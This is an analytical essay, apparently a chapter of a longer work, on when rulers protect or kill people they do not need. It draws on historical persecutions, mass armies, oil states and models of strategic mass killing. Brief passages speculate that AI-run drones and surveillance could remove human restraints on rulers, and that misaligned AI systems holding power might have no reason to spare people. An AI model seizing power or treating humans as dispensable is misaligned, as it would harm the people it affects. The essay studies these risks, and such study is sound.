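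The Nazi leadership gave up workers it needed in order to kill people it hated. The security police also searched the camps for Jews, intellectuals and Communist officials among the Soviet prisoners and had them shot, however fit they were. The lowest estimates of the number killed in this operation are around 140,000.

Hatred this strong can outweigh a very large need, so being useful is not enough to keep people safe. It is also not always necessary. The Geneva Convention exempted captured British and American officers from work, and there is no sign that Germany starved them for being idle. The Nazis regarded the British and Americans as racial equals. Britain and the United States also held German prisoners, which gave Germany a practical reason for restraint. The Soviet Union held German prisoners too and offered to respect the convention if Germany did, but Germany never replied.

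### Jewish communities during the Black Death

The prisoners are a single case in which many things changed at once, but medieval towns can be compared across many places. When the Black Death reached Europe in 1347, people in many towns accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells. *Negative shocks and mass persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) examines whether towns that lost more people to the plague were more likely to persecute their Jewish communities.

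Jedwab and colleagues expected plague deaths to have two opposing effects on the persecution of Jews. The more people died, the angrier the survivors might be with those they blamed, which would make persecution more likely (the scapegoating effect). But the plague also wrecked trade and credit, which might make Jews' services more valuable, since in many towns they were moneylenders, merchants and doctors (what the paper calls the complementarities effect).

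Their main sample consists of the 124 towns that had a Jewish community in 1347 and for which they could estimate plague deaths. A pogrom or an expulsion took place in 58 of them (47%) between 1347 and 1352. They then estimated the chance of persecution P from the percentage of the town's people who died, M:

P = 0.831 − 0.009 × M

The equation gives a 65% chance of persecution in a town that lost 20% of its people and a 29% chance in one that lost 60%. The pattern is real but weak, since mortality accounts for only about 12% of the variation in persecution between towns.

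How hard the plague struck each town was largely a matter of chance. Venice lost 60% of its people and Milan 15%. Before 1347, towns that later suffered heavy losses had been no more or less likely than other towns to persecute Jews, which makes it less likely that they were simply more tolerant. But a town where most people were dead or dying also had fewer people left to form a mob, which could produce the same pattern even if nobody valued Jewish lenders.

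The best evidence against that objection comes from differences between towns with similar losses. Persecution was less likely where Jews lent money or served the trading sector, and in larger towns with better trade connections. High mortality gave less protection in towns near places where people had accused Jews of poisoning wells or of ritual murder, and in towns that the plague first reached at Christmas or Easter, when Christians traditionally blamed Jews for the death of Jesus. A shortage of rioters would not obviously explain either pattern. But the study does not directly measure how much a town depended on its Jews, and even the size of the Jewish community is unknown for most of the towns.

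Jedwab and colleagues also point out that a town was not a single decision maker. Officials collected taxes from Jewish communities and could see what they did for trade, while ordinary townspeople were more likely to believe the rumours. A crowd could therefore kill people whose community was valuable to the council. In Toulon, 11 of the 155 people at a municipal assembly in 1285 were Jews. On the night before Palm Sunday in 1348, attackers pillaged the town's Jewish street and killed 40 people.

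### Lenders whom a town could replace

Jews had an advantage as moneylenders because the Catholic Church restricted lending at interest by Christians and because Jews were more likely to be literate. After the Reformation began in 1517, they lost this advantage in the parts of Germany that became Protestant, because Christians there could now compete with them. Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, studied more than 1,000 German cities over 600 years and found that persecutions and anti-Jewish publications then became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones. The change was larger in cities where Jews had already established themselves as moneylenders.

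Jewish lenders were presumably as good at their work in 1550 as in 1500, but their neighbours had less to lose by driving them out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town's merchants gain 100 florins a year from loans by Jewish lenders and could gain only 20 from anyone else's. Driving out the Jewish lenders would cost the merchants 80 florins a year. If Christian lenders then set up in the town and offer loans worth 95, it would cost them only 5. The protection a group gets from being useful depends on how much others would lose by replacing it, so the group can lose that protection without becoming any less capable.

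Competition removes protection and, worse, gives some people a reason to attack. Expelling a town's only moneylenders hurts everyone who borrows, but once there are also Christian lenders, they gain customers from the expulsion.

Competition from Christian bankers is the better explanation for why the change was greater in cities with established Jewish moneylenders, but it is not the only one. The Reformation also changed religion, and Protestant preachers could have stirred up hatred without any help from those bankers. Preaching alone would not explain the difference between cities, but it might if debtors in the cities with Jewish moneylenders already resented their creditors and were readier to listen. Jedwab and colleagues cite research by Saumitra Jha that gives the competition account some support. In Indian cities with Hindu majorities, tolerance of Muslims also depended on whether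 they provided services that complemented their neighbours' work or competed with it.

### The cost of keeping people alive

Jewish lenders fed themselves and paid taxes, often special ones. Towns didn't have to support them, so their usefulness only had to outweigh their neighbours' hostility. A prisoner of war depended on his captors for food, and they could kill him simply by not feeding him. His work had to be worth more than the food he ate, in a country that was taking food from others. The same amount of usefulness therefore protects people much better when they can support themselves.

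Protection also arrived more slowly than it disappeared. Hitler could decide in a day that he needed the prisoners, but the decision took months to change what they ate, and by then many were too ill to recover. A worker who fell sick could lose his claim to food almost at once. Among the medieval towns, the protection associated with heavy plague losses was only about half as strong in the second half of the fourteenth century, and Jedwab and colleagues found no such protection over the following centuries.

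## Soldiers, consent and oil: states that needed the public less

In February 1918, during the First World War, the British parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30. Until then, about two in five men had been unable to vote, including many soldiers. Servicemen could now vote at 19, while conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years. A state that needs people badly enough may have to give them political rights as well as food and safety.

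The sociologist Stanislav Andreski built a general theory on exchanges like this in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). It centers on the share of the population under arms, which he called the military participation ratio. He argued that when a few specialists do the fighting, such as mounted knights, they can hold everyone else down, but that privileges shrink when most men fight. His ratio combines the ruler's need for soldiers with the threat they pose, because farmers who are armed to fight for a ruler can also rebel.

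### Railways and the size of armies

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) measured this share for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Its averages cover only years when a power was at war.

| Century | Average size of forces | Average share of population | Highest share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% | 19.0% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% | 8.2% |
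| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% | 16.1% |

The 19% figure is for Sweden in 1632, which relied heavily on foreign troops. The next highest share in that century was 5.6%. Armies grew fivefold between the seventeenth century and the nineteenth, but populations grew too, so the share of people under arms hardly changed. That share then doubled in the twentieth century.

Onorato and colleagues think railways made mass armies possible. Before railways, an army had to find most of its food along the way, and a million men in one place would soon have starved. Trains could bring in enough food. To test this explanation, they compare each country's forces before and after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in war. After that date, forces were about 2 million men larger on average, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher.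 The French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the nation in arms, made no detectable difference across the thirteen powers.

After 1970, when cruise missiles became practical, the share fell by about as much as it had risen. A state that can hit a distant target precisely has less use for a million infantrymen. This half of the argument has weaker support, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and nuclear weapons had already changed how they fought. The railway result could also be misleading if states that wanted large armies built more track, but research that Onorato and colleagues cite found that governments expecting war usually took over existing railways rather than building longer ones.

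A state that needs millions of soldiers can't easily pay them what they would earn at home, so it drafts them. For most of the nineteenth century, European states let rich men avoid conscription by buying a substitute or claiming an exemption. Austria ended these privileges in 1868, Russia in 1874 and France in 1905. France had also briefly tried ending them in the 1790s.

### Conscription and taxes on the rich

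Scheve and Stasavage, in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, traced the top rates of income and inheritance tax in twenty countries from 1800 to 2013. The rates were very low in the nineteenth century, rose steeply with the world wars and later fell. Scheve told Stanford News (2016) that in countries that raised mass armies for the First World War, top income tax rates passed 70% during or just after the war. Some passed 90% in the Second World War. In the United States, the top rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918.

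Their explanation is more about fairness than money. The countries most desperate for money were not the ones that taxed the rich most. The state conscripted workers but not capital, and owners of capital often profited from war orders, so left-wing parties could now say that the rich owed something in return. The British Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth".

*Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012), a separate study of inheritance taxes, found little evidence that wider suffrage raised them and very strong evidence that mass mobilization did. Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion about income tax, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She counted wars in which more than 2% of the population served. But Scheve also found that democracies responded to mass mobilization much more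 strongly than other states did. Service gave ordinary people a good argument, and having the vote as well seems to have helped.

Other researchers have found limits to the effect. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, report that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to stop it. Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, found that countries whose factories and buildings were heavily damaged raised taxes on the rich much less, because they wanted capital for rebuilding. Their conscripts had presumably sacrificed at least as much as anyone else's, so a government that needed soldiers didn't always reward them.

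The link with political rights is weaker still. Russia made conscription universal in 1874, but the tsar did not concede an elected parliament until the revolution of 1905. The Soviet Union mobilized many millions of people after 1941 without giving them free elections. Onorato and colleagues suggest that mass mobilization accompanies equal citizenship rather than democracy. Their example is the Chinese Communist army of the 1940s, whose soldiers had seen land reform abolish the landlords' privileges. The influence may also run the other way, since people who already have rights may be more willing to fight.

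### What rivalry gave and what it cost

States raised these armies because their rivals did. Rivalry therefore led to the concessions, but also to the deaths of about 9 million soldiers in the First World War. Around 750,000 of them were British and did not live to use the vote. An empire without strong neighbours would have had less reason to give its farmers the vote or send them to the front.

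Even a state with dangerous rivals did not always need its own subjects to fight. In the seventeenth century, about half of the Dutch Republic's soldiers were foreigners, according to a historian on whom Onorato and colleagues rely. In several battles late in the Thirty Years War, more than four fifths of the soldiers under Swedish command were foreigners. A ruler with enough money could hire an army abroad and owe his own people nothing for military service. Weapons that need no soldiers would let every rich state fight without relying on its own people.

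Scheve and Stasavage do not expect the high wartime taxes on the rich to return, because precision weapons and drones have made mass armies unnecessary. The United States fought in Iraq and Afghanistan with volunteers and lowered taxes on the rich during those wars.

But ordinary people kept much of what they had gained. In the twenty countries, tax revenue rose from 9% of national output in 1900 to 20% in 1950. Government revenue kept rising, to 43%, even as top tax rates fell, and a good deal of it paid for pensions, schools and health care. These governments needed fewer soldiers, but they still depended on people's wages for revenue and on their votes for office, so the end of the mass army cannot show what happens when a state stops needing people altogether.

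### Why rulers depend on willing obedience

A government can force some people to obey, but not everyone at once. Suppose one guard can control fifty unwilling people. A country of five million unwilling people then needs 100,000 guards. If the guards are unwilling too, they need 2,000 guards of their own, who need 40, who need at least one. Somewhere along the chain, people have to obey without anyone forcing them.

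Legitimacy here means obedience that need not be forced. People may obey because they believe in the ruler's right to rule, out of habit or for a good salary, and their obedience does not imply that the ruler deserves it. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own soldiers "like men, by their opinion".

Soldiers have sometimes withdrawn that obedience. In March 1917, troops in Petrograd refused to go on shooting at crowds and joined them, which helped force the tsar to abdicate within days. Many of these troops were wartime recruits, armed because the tsar needed soldiers to fight Germany.

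A refusal to obey matters less when the ruler can replace the person who refuses. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and sent the troops in under other officers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which human soldiers and police restrain a government. If the government does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. They can also refuse particular orders, as units or as individuals. Officials have a milder version of the same power, because someone has to interpret a law before anyone can enforce it.

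Machines could weaken both restraints. An armed drone has no relatives in the crowd, and if the 100,000 guards in the example were reliable machines, a human ruler would need willing obedience only from the few people who maintained and directed them. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a state predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on the government.

The ruler would still have to rely on the machines. If they were misaligned AI systems, he would have replaced soldiers whose sympathies he roughly understood with systems whose goals he did not know. That might be dangerous for him, but it would not help the crowd unless the systems had some reason to spare it. If the systems themselves held power, they might need willing obedience only from each other.

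### Oil and democracy

No government has yet replaced its taxpayers and soldiers with machines. The nearest real case is a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Ross proposed three reasons. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend freely, which weakens public demand for a say in government. It can also afford a larger security force. Finally, oil can enrich a country without moving people into the industrial and service jobs that elsewhere made them harder to rule without their consent.

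Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected mainly that comparing different countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia is less democratic than Denmark, but it was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. They instead followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on their resources. Some of their results even suggested that resources helped democracy.

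Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's data. They argued that oil's effect on democracy changed during the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in poorer countries and took much of the profit. Governments then nationalized the industry and kept far more of the money. When Andersen and Ross let the effect differ between the two periods, they found that oil wealth made a transition to democracy less likely in the later period.

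Splitting the data there makes sense, because oil can free a government from its taxpayers only if the government gets the money. But the later period is short, and democracy was also spreading through Latin America and eastern Europe at the time. Something other than oil might explain why the Gulf monarchies did not follow. On balance, the evidence gives moderate support to the claim that oil income helps existing autocracies survive, and much less to the claim that oil turns democracies into autocracies. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) studied oil discoveries and found that most states became less democratic afterwards, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not.

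### Rich states with poor and healthy people

The dispute about democracy leaves open how people live in oil states, because an undemocratic government can still keep its people healthy. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025, quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades.

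In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, well below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109 and remained above the average of 89 for sub-Saharan Africa. The president's small entourage controlled the country's oil money, and the state hardly existed outside the security services.

The comparison slightly favors Oman, which had exported oil since 1967, while Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began only in the 1990s. Still, fifteen years of oil money should have been enough to bring Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality below the average of a poor region.

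Neither ruler needed much tax from his people, so the need for tax does not explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think threats to the ruler explain it. They expect a ruler with resource income to share it with a small circle unless he fears for his position, and they find that threats of revolt led most of the Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, rebels held much of the south. He fought them, but he also built schools and clinics.

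In Qatar, citizens and migrants live very differently under the same ruler. Citizens make up little more than a tenth of the population, and most of the rest are migrant workers and their families.

| | Income | Health | Rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most people in Equatorial Guinea | Abject poverty, according to Eibl and Hertog | 109 infant deaths per thousand births in 2010 | The same president since 1979, with no real chance of voting him out |
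| Citizens of Qatar | No income tax, well-paid state jobs, free schooling | Fewer than 10 infant deaths per thousand births in the country as a whole | An emir rules, and citizens have elected part of the national council only once, in 2021 |
| Low-paid migrants in Qatar | A legal minimum of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month since 2021, plus food and lodging | Dangerous heat for people who work outdoors | No vote, no right to form a union, and residence that depends on a sponsor |

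Pradhan, Kjellstrom and colleagues (2019) studied deaths among Nepali workers in Qatar between 2009 and 2017. They estimated that better protection from heat could have prevented as many as 200 of the 571 deaths from heart disease and related causes.

The citizens are better off than the migrants, even though the state needs the migrants' work more. Migrants build the roads and run the ports, while the state could sell its gas without most of its citizens. But an employer can replace one migrant with another, and a migrant who complains may lose the right to stay. Until 2020 most migrants also needed their employer's permission to change jobs. As with the Russian serfs, the people whose labour was in demand could not easily leave. Many migrants still earn more than they would at home, which is why they come.

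The citizens' comfort is harder to explain. The ruling family may care about people who share its language, religion and often ancestry. It may also want loyal citizens in a country where foreigners outnumber them by almost nine to one. Both explanations fit the facts, but they would imply very different things for people under a power that neither cared about them nor wanted their loyalty.

### How writers on AI use the oil states

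*The Intelligence Curse* takes its title from the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse than others. It argues that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. Advanced AI would bring in money without people, whatever happened to wages in the meantime, so the essays predict that states will stop investing in schools, infrastructure and welfare. They expect a stronger effect than oil's because AI will not run out, which gives states less reason to diversify, and because it could replace the soldiers and officials an oil state still employs.

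Some countries have escaped, according to the essays. Norway saved its oil income in a fund worth more than $300,000 per person, which the essays attribute to the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil. According to the essays, fear of revolt probably would not protect people as it did in Oman, because a regime that gives way to threats can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless.

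This second point is persuasive, but some of the supporting examples are weak. The essays describe the misery of the Democratic Republic of the Congo alongside its $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but minerals bring a government no income until they are mined. By the essays' own figures, mining provides about a third of Congolese state revenue and oil about 30% of Norway's. The two countries depend on resources to nearly the same degree but have treated their people very differently, and decades of war in Congo explain much of that difference.

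*Gradual Disempowerment* uses oil states more cautiously. Kulveit and colleagues cite them to show that a government that depends less on its citizens is less constrained by them, but they do not claim that it must then let them starve. They expect the same effect if AI systems come to produce most of the tax revenue, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

They also think redistribution would carry its own risk. If citizens live on payments from the state rather than paying taxes to it, the state gains economic power over them. Qatar's citizens, who are in roughly this position, live well but have little say over how long that will last.

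In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing the use of AI models, partly to keep governments from losing interest in their citizens. In support, they write that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil and that most of these countries' citizens "live in abject poverty".

This is plainly wrong for Oman. Its child deaths have fallen to 9 per thousand births, which does not happen in a country where most people live in abject poverty. It is also wrong for Saudi Arabia. The World Bank puts both countries in its highest income group, and Saudi citizens have free public schooling and health care and many government jobs. Average income can hide poverty, and Saudi Arabia does have poor citizens, about whom its government publishes little, but nothing suggests that they are the majority. Most Venezuelans did fall into poverty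 after 2014, when the oil price and then oil production collapsed. But this happened because the state lost its oil income, so Venezuela is a poor example of what governments do when they have plenty of it.

The mistake matters because the Gulf states are the best evidence against the idea that governments always neglect people whose taxes they do not need. With the mistake corrected, the case for Irwin and colleagues' tax would rest on the risk of neglect rather than its certainty, and would be easier to defend.

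### Why an oil state is only a partial test

A state with oil needs less tax from its public, but it still needs guards, clerks and engineers. *The Intelligence Curse* puts oil's share of Saudi state revenue at 75%, yet the king needs many thousands of people to protect him and carry out his decisions. If the government let everyone else starve, some of those people's relatives would starve too.

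Some oil states have tried to loosen this tie by hiring foreigners. Bahrain, where a Sunni family rules a largely Shia population, has recruited many of its police from Sunni communities abroad. But foreign police still want wages and may go home if the job becomes too dangerous.

Oil also leaves a ruler vulnerable to his people in a way that AI might not. A few rebels can blow up a pipeline, so he has a reason to buy off the people who live near it, though he may also see a reason to kill or expel them. He also needs buyers for the oil. Those abroad are mostly economies made up of human workers and consumers, and their governments occasionally object when a ruler massacres people.

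Most of these differences are reasons a power with no human guards, officials or customers might treat people worse than oil states do. The poverty of Equatorial Guinea is therefore stronger evidence about such a power than the clinics of Oman, because Equatorial Guinea's ruler neglected his people even though he still needed some of them. Oman's ruler built clinics because he feared rebels, and a power that could easily defeat any rebellion would need some other reason to build them.

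## People who are not needed but can fight back

Sultan Qaboos of Oman answered a rebellion partly with schools and clinics. Sudan's government also had growing oil income when rebels took up arms in the western region of Darfur in 2003, but it responded by backing militias. They killed between roughly 70,000 and 400,000 of the region's 6.5 million people and drove about 1.8 million from their homes. *Strategic Mass Killings*, by the economists Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010), uses Darfur to illustrate the general problem of when a ruling group gains by killing people it could have governed.

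*Strategic Mass Killings* (2015), the version they published five years later, uses a model that needs little more than arithmetic. It assumes that rulers care only about their own group's income. Few real rulers are like that, but the assumption isolates the financial motive for mass killing from other influences, such as hatred, which can add to it, or mercy, which can outweigh it.

### When peace pays the rulers

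Two groups share a country, and one of them governs it. Each person produces b units of output a year. The government also receives R units a year from a resource such as oil, which takes little labour to extract. The rulers offer the other group part of the total, and that group can rebel if the offer is too low. A rebellion destroys d units of that year's income, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the population. The winners can kill the losers and keep everything from then on. The rulers can instead keep all of this year's income and kill the other group before it rebels.

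One unit of income next year is worth δ units now, where δ is less than 1. If δ is 0.9, a steady income of 1 unit a year, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10.

Suppose the country has 100 people (N), of whom 60 belong to the ruling group (N_j) and 40 to the other. Resource income is 20 and a rebellion would destroy 10. (These numbers are invented.)

When b = 1, the 40 get 110 units if they rebel and win, which is what the war leaves of that year's income. If they then kill the losers, they produce 40 units a year themselves and collect the 20 from the resource. That income of 60 a year, starting next year, is worth 540 now, so winning is worth 650 and a 40% chance of winning is worth 260. The rulers have to offer at least that much to prevent a rebellion. The country's whole income of 120 a year is worth 1,200, so peace leaves the rulers 940.

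If they kill the other group, they keep all 120 this year and have 80 a year afterwards, which is worth 840. Peace is worth 100 units more to them, because the 40 people will produce more in future than it takes to keep them from rebelling.

If b falls to 0, everyone lives on the resource. Rebels who won would get 10 units this year and 20 a year afterwards, worth 190 in all. The rulers therefore have to give potential rebels 76 units to buy them off, and get no production in return.

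| | b = 1 | b = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the country's whole income | 1,200 | 200 |
| Cost of preventing a rebellion | 260 | 76 |
| What the rulers have if they keep the peace | 940 | 124 |
| What the rulers have if they kill the other group | 840 | 200 |

In general, peace pays the rulers if

R < (d − bN)(1 − δ) + δbN_j

In the example, the right-hand side is 45 when b is 1, well above the resource income of 20, but only 1 when b is 0. The rulers' preference switches when b drops below about 0.43, so the other group stops being safe while its members still produce more than two fifths of what they used to.

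When b = 0, no amount of war damage can make peace the better choice. The condition becomes R < d(1 − δ), which can't hold because a rebellion cannot destroy more than all of the country's income in a year.

### The same people without the power to rebel

The rulers in the example want to be rid of the 40 people because these people produce nothing and the rulers must still give them 76 units to pacify them. This does not mean that rulers have a motive to kill anyone who is useless to them. In a variation on the published model where the other group has no chance of winning a rebellion, the rulers do not have to offer it anything.

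| | People who can rebel | People who cannot rebel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful (b = 1) | Peace 940, killing 840 | Peace 1,200, killing 840 |
| Useless (b = 0) | Peace 124, killing 200 | Peace 200, killing 200 |

The rulers have the strongest reason to keep people alive when those people are useful and cannot rebel. Plantation slaves were in roughly this position. People in this position get none of the 1,200 units.

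When people are useless and cannot rebel, the rulers have 200 units whether those people live or die. Uselessness alone gives the rulers no motive to kill, so small gains or losses can decide what they do. If killing takes 1 unit in wages and ammunition, the rulers leave the people alone. But if the people also use up 0.2 units a year of something the rulers want, the rulers lose 2 units over time by sparing them, which is more than killing them would take. The rulers then kill them unless they care enough about these people to give up the 2 units.

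Rulers who do not need a group would have to care about it much more to spare it if it could rebel than if it were powerless. Its survival would have to be worth more than 76 units to them. Rulers who would sacrifice at most 10 units for the group would kill it if it could rebel, even though they would spare it if it were powerless.

The tie at 200 also depends on people staying alive when they receive nothing. Farmers can survive this way on land that nobody else wants, but the Soviet prisoners of 1941 could not.

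Most real groups are somewhere between a 40% chance of winning and no chance at all. With b at 1, the rulers prefer peace as long as the other group's chance of winning is below about 55%. People whose work is worth something can therefore be quite dangerous before the rulers gain by killing them. With b at 0, any chance above zero is enough if killing costs nothing. If killing costs 1 unit, a chance of about one in 190 is enough. A useless group that could overthrow its rulers only with a lot of luck is financially in more danger than one that could never do it. (Whether people could threaten AI systems in this way is a separate matter.)

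Being unneeded and being powerless can therefore have opposite effects. When people lose their power, they lose their share of the income, but rulers may also no longer have a reason to kill them.

### Fighting back as protection

Killing looks easy in the example because the victims do not resist. Suppose instead that the 40 people can see preparations for a massacre and will rebel as soon as they do. The rulers can then choose only between peace and war. At b = 0, war gives them a 60% chance of 190 units, which is worth 114, while peace is worth 124, so they would rather pay and keep the peace.

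But the rulers also want to be able to strike without warning, and the other group knows it. The rulers may promise to keep sharing the oil money, but once the others have laid down their weapons, the rulers gain 76 units by breaking that promise. The other group may therefore rebel even though the offer is fair. On average, the rulers then get 114 units and the rebels 76. The rebels end up no better off than if they had accepted the offer and the rulers had kept it, and the rulers end up worse off. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it resembles Olson's point that no court can hold an absolute ruler to his word.

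A 2010 draft by Esteban and colleagues models something similar. The group out of power decides whether to rebel, both sides choose how much to put into fighting, and whoever holds power at the end decides how many of the others to kill. The rulers make the same decision about a group that never rebelled as about one that fought and lost, because they consider only what they would gain from then on. The only benefit of submitting is therefore avoiding the fighting itself.

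The prospect of a massacre also makes wars more intense. In the draft, a side's chance of winning is its share of total spending on the fight, so two evenly matched sides each spend a quarter of the difference between winning and losing. If losing costs a group 40 units of income, each side spends 10. If losing means death, which each side counts as a loss of 200, each spends 50. Esteban and colleagues call this effect the "shadow of mass killings" and expect it in countries with two large groups, where either side might kill the other after winning. Where one group is much larger, they expect only that group to consider mass killing, and the smaller one to fight harder to make up for it.

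Being able to fight back therefore protects people best when the rulers cannot surprise them and war would destroy a lot, and badly when the rulers can kill quickly and lose little income. The difference between 124 and 114 is the 10 units that a war would destroy. If a war destroyed nothing, the rulers at b = 0 would be indifferent between war and peace even against people who were ready for them.

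### When outsiders demand fair shares

In the 2010 draft, foreign governments or a commitment to democracy can force rulers to share their income even without a threat of revolt. The draft's parameter λ sets how close the share of the group out of power must come to an equal share per head, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (fully equal). The group in power gains by killing everyone in the other group if λ is greater than the proportion of government revenue that comes from taxing people's output.

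Suppose again that there are 60 rulers and 40 others, and that the government collects 20 units in taxes and 20 from oil. Taxes make up half the revenue, so the rulers' preference changes when λ passes 0.5. If the rulers kill the 40, they lose 8 units of tax and keep the other 32 units of revenue.

| Required fairness (λ) | Revenue the rulers keep if they spare the others | Revenue the rulers keep if they kill them all |
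| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 35.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 32.0 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 27.2 | 32 |

A demand for fairer treatment can thus make killing more profitable. If taxes yielded nothing, any λ above 0 would be enough. If λ were also 0, the rulers would keep the same 20 units either way, so the draft and the published model give the same result for people who are useless and have no claim.

In this version, the rulers do worse by killing some of the people than by killing nobody or everybody. At λ = 0.55 they keep 31.2 units if they kill nobody, about 31.0 if they kill ten people and 32 if they kill all forty. The first deaths reduce tax revenue and barely change the shares, but after the last ones the rulers no longer have to share. An outside power that would certainly step in after ten deaths could therefore prevent all the deaths, while one that enforced only the sharing could do harm.

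Esteban, Morelli and Rohner therefore warn in *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings* (2016) that outsiders should consider a country's economy and social divisions before threatening to intervene or demanding better terms for a defeated minority. Darfur fits the warning fairly well. Peace agreements elsewhere in Sudan had raised the prospect of elections, and it was becoming clear that foreign governments were reluctant to send troops. But Esteban and colleagues chose Darfur because it fits, so it illustrates their argument but does little to test it. The rulers in the table kill because outsiders guarantee the victims' share of the money but not their lives, so the table is not a case against fairness.

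### Killing in civil wars and in wars between states

The model implies that the danger should be greatest in civil wars, because the two sides usually still live under one government and draw on one budget afterward. The size of the losing group therefore affects what the winners can keep. The losers of a war between states go back to a country with its own budget and have no claim on the winner's.

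According to the 2010 draft, mass killing accompanied 50 of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000 (33%) and none of 23 wars between states. Researchers commonly define mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 civilians. If wars between states had carried the same risk as civil wars, the chance of no mass killing in any of the 23 would have been about one in 10,000, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

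The starting date matters, though. Mass killings took place in Korea between 1950 and 1953, during a war that was partly between states and partly a civil war. A count that began in 1939 would also include Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union.

The difference has another possible explanation besides the model. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay 2004), the source of the count's data on killings, studied 147 wars from 1945 to 2000 and found that mass killing was often a deliberate method of fighting guerrillas. Guerrillas depend on villagers for food, shelter and information, so an army that cannot find the guerrillas can attack the villagers instead. Mass killing was much more likely when the guerrillas had strong local support or seriously threatened the regime. Most wars between states involve regular armies with their own supplies, which gives the enemy less reason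 to attack villagers. That alone could account for much of the difference.

The two explanations differ about timing. An army that kills villagers to starve out guerrillas should stop once it has beaten them, while rulers who want to avoid sharing their income have the most to gain from killing after they have won. In their 2016 chapter, Esteban and colleagues write that mass killings typically happen at the end of civil wars, which favours their own account. They had assumed this in the draft to keep the model simple, while admitting that armies sometimes kill civilians during the fighting too. Both explanations may be right about different wars. In both, the victims belong to a population that the government regards as dangerous, and their usefulness was not enough to protect them.

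### Evidence on oil and on the value of work

The model also predicts that mass killing is more likely where the government has a large income from resources and where labour produces little, because the rulers then lose little by killing workers. The 2015 study tested these predictions across countries and across ethnic groups, and reported that both comparisons confirm the role of oil, gas and diamonds.

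The evidence on oil is the closest thing in the historical record to a test of what happens when a group that can fight back becomes less useful. But oil's effects are hard to separate, because it makes a government less dependent on taxes and is also worth fighting over and pays for weapons. Small ethnic groups living above oilfields seem to offer the clearest evidence, but their cases are the most ambiguous. Rulers would lose few workers by killing such a group, but they might also want the oil under its villages, much as colonial settlers wanted land.

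The evidence on productivity is more mixed. Esteban and colleagues review earlier research, some of which found fewer mass killings in richer countries, as the model predicts. But Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat found that the risk was highest at intermediate incomes. If low productivity were the main danger, the poorest countries should have had the highest risk. Perhaps very poor governments lack the means to kill on that scale. If so, a country's income reflects the rulers' strength as well as the value of their subjects' work, and the two are hard to separate.

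### Empires and rival states in the war counts

The figures are much weaker evidence for rivalry over unification than a score of 50 to nil might suggest. In these figures, mass killing happened inside states, where one government claimed control, and not in wars between independent states.

In a civil war, at least two armed groups are fighting over one territory, so unification has failed. The figures are therefore some evidence that a contested government is dangerous, but little evidence about one that nobody can challenge. They also cover only wars, which leaves out empires that kept the peace for a century and rival states that never fought. A fair comparison of the two arrangements would require the number of people killed per year under each.

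Some of the worst unchallenged governments are missing too. According to Esteban and colleagues, the rulers of Cambodia, of China during the Cultural Revolution and of Stalin's Soviet Union carried out mass killings with no armed opposition to fight. These cases count against unification and also pose a problem for the idea that powerless people are fairly safe. The victims could not have won a rebellion, but these governments often imagined enemies everywhere, and a ruler may kill people over a threat that isn't real.

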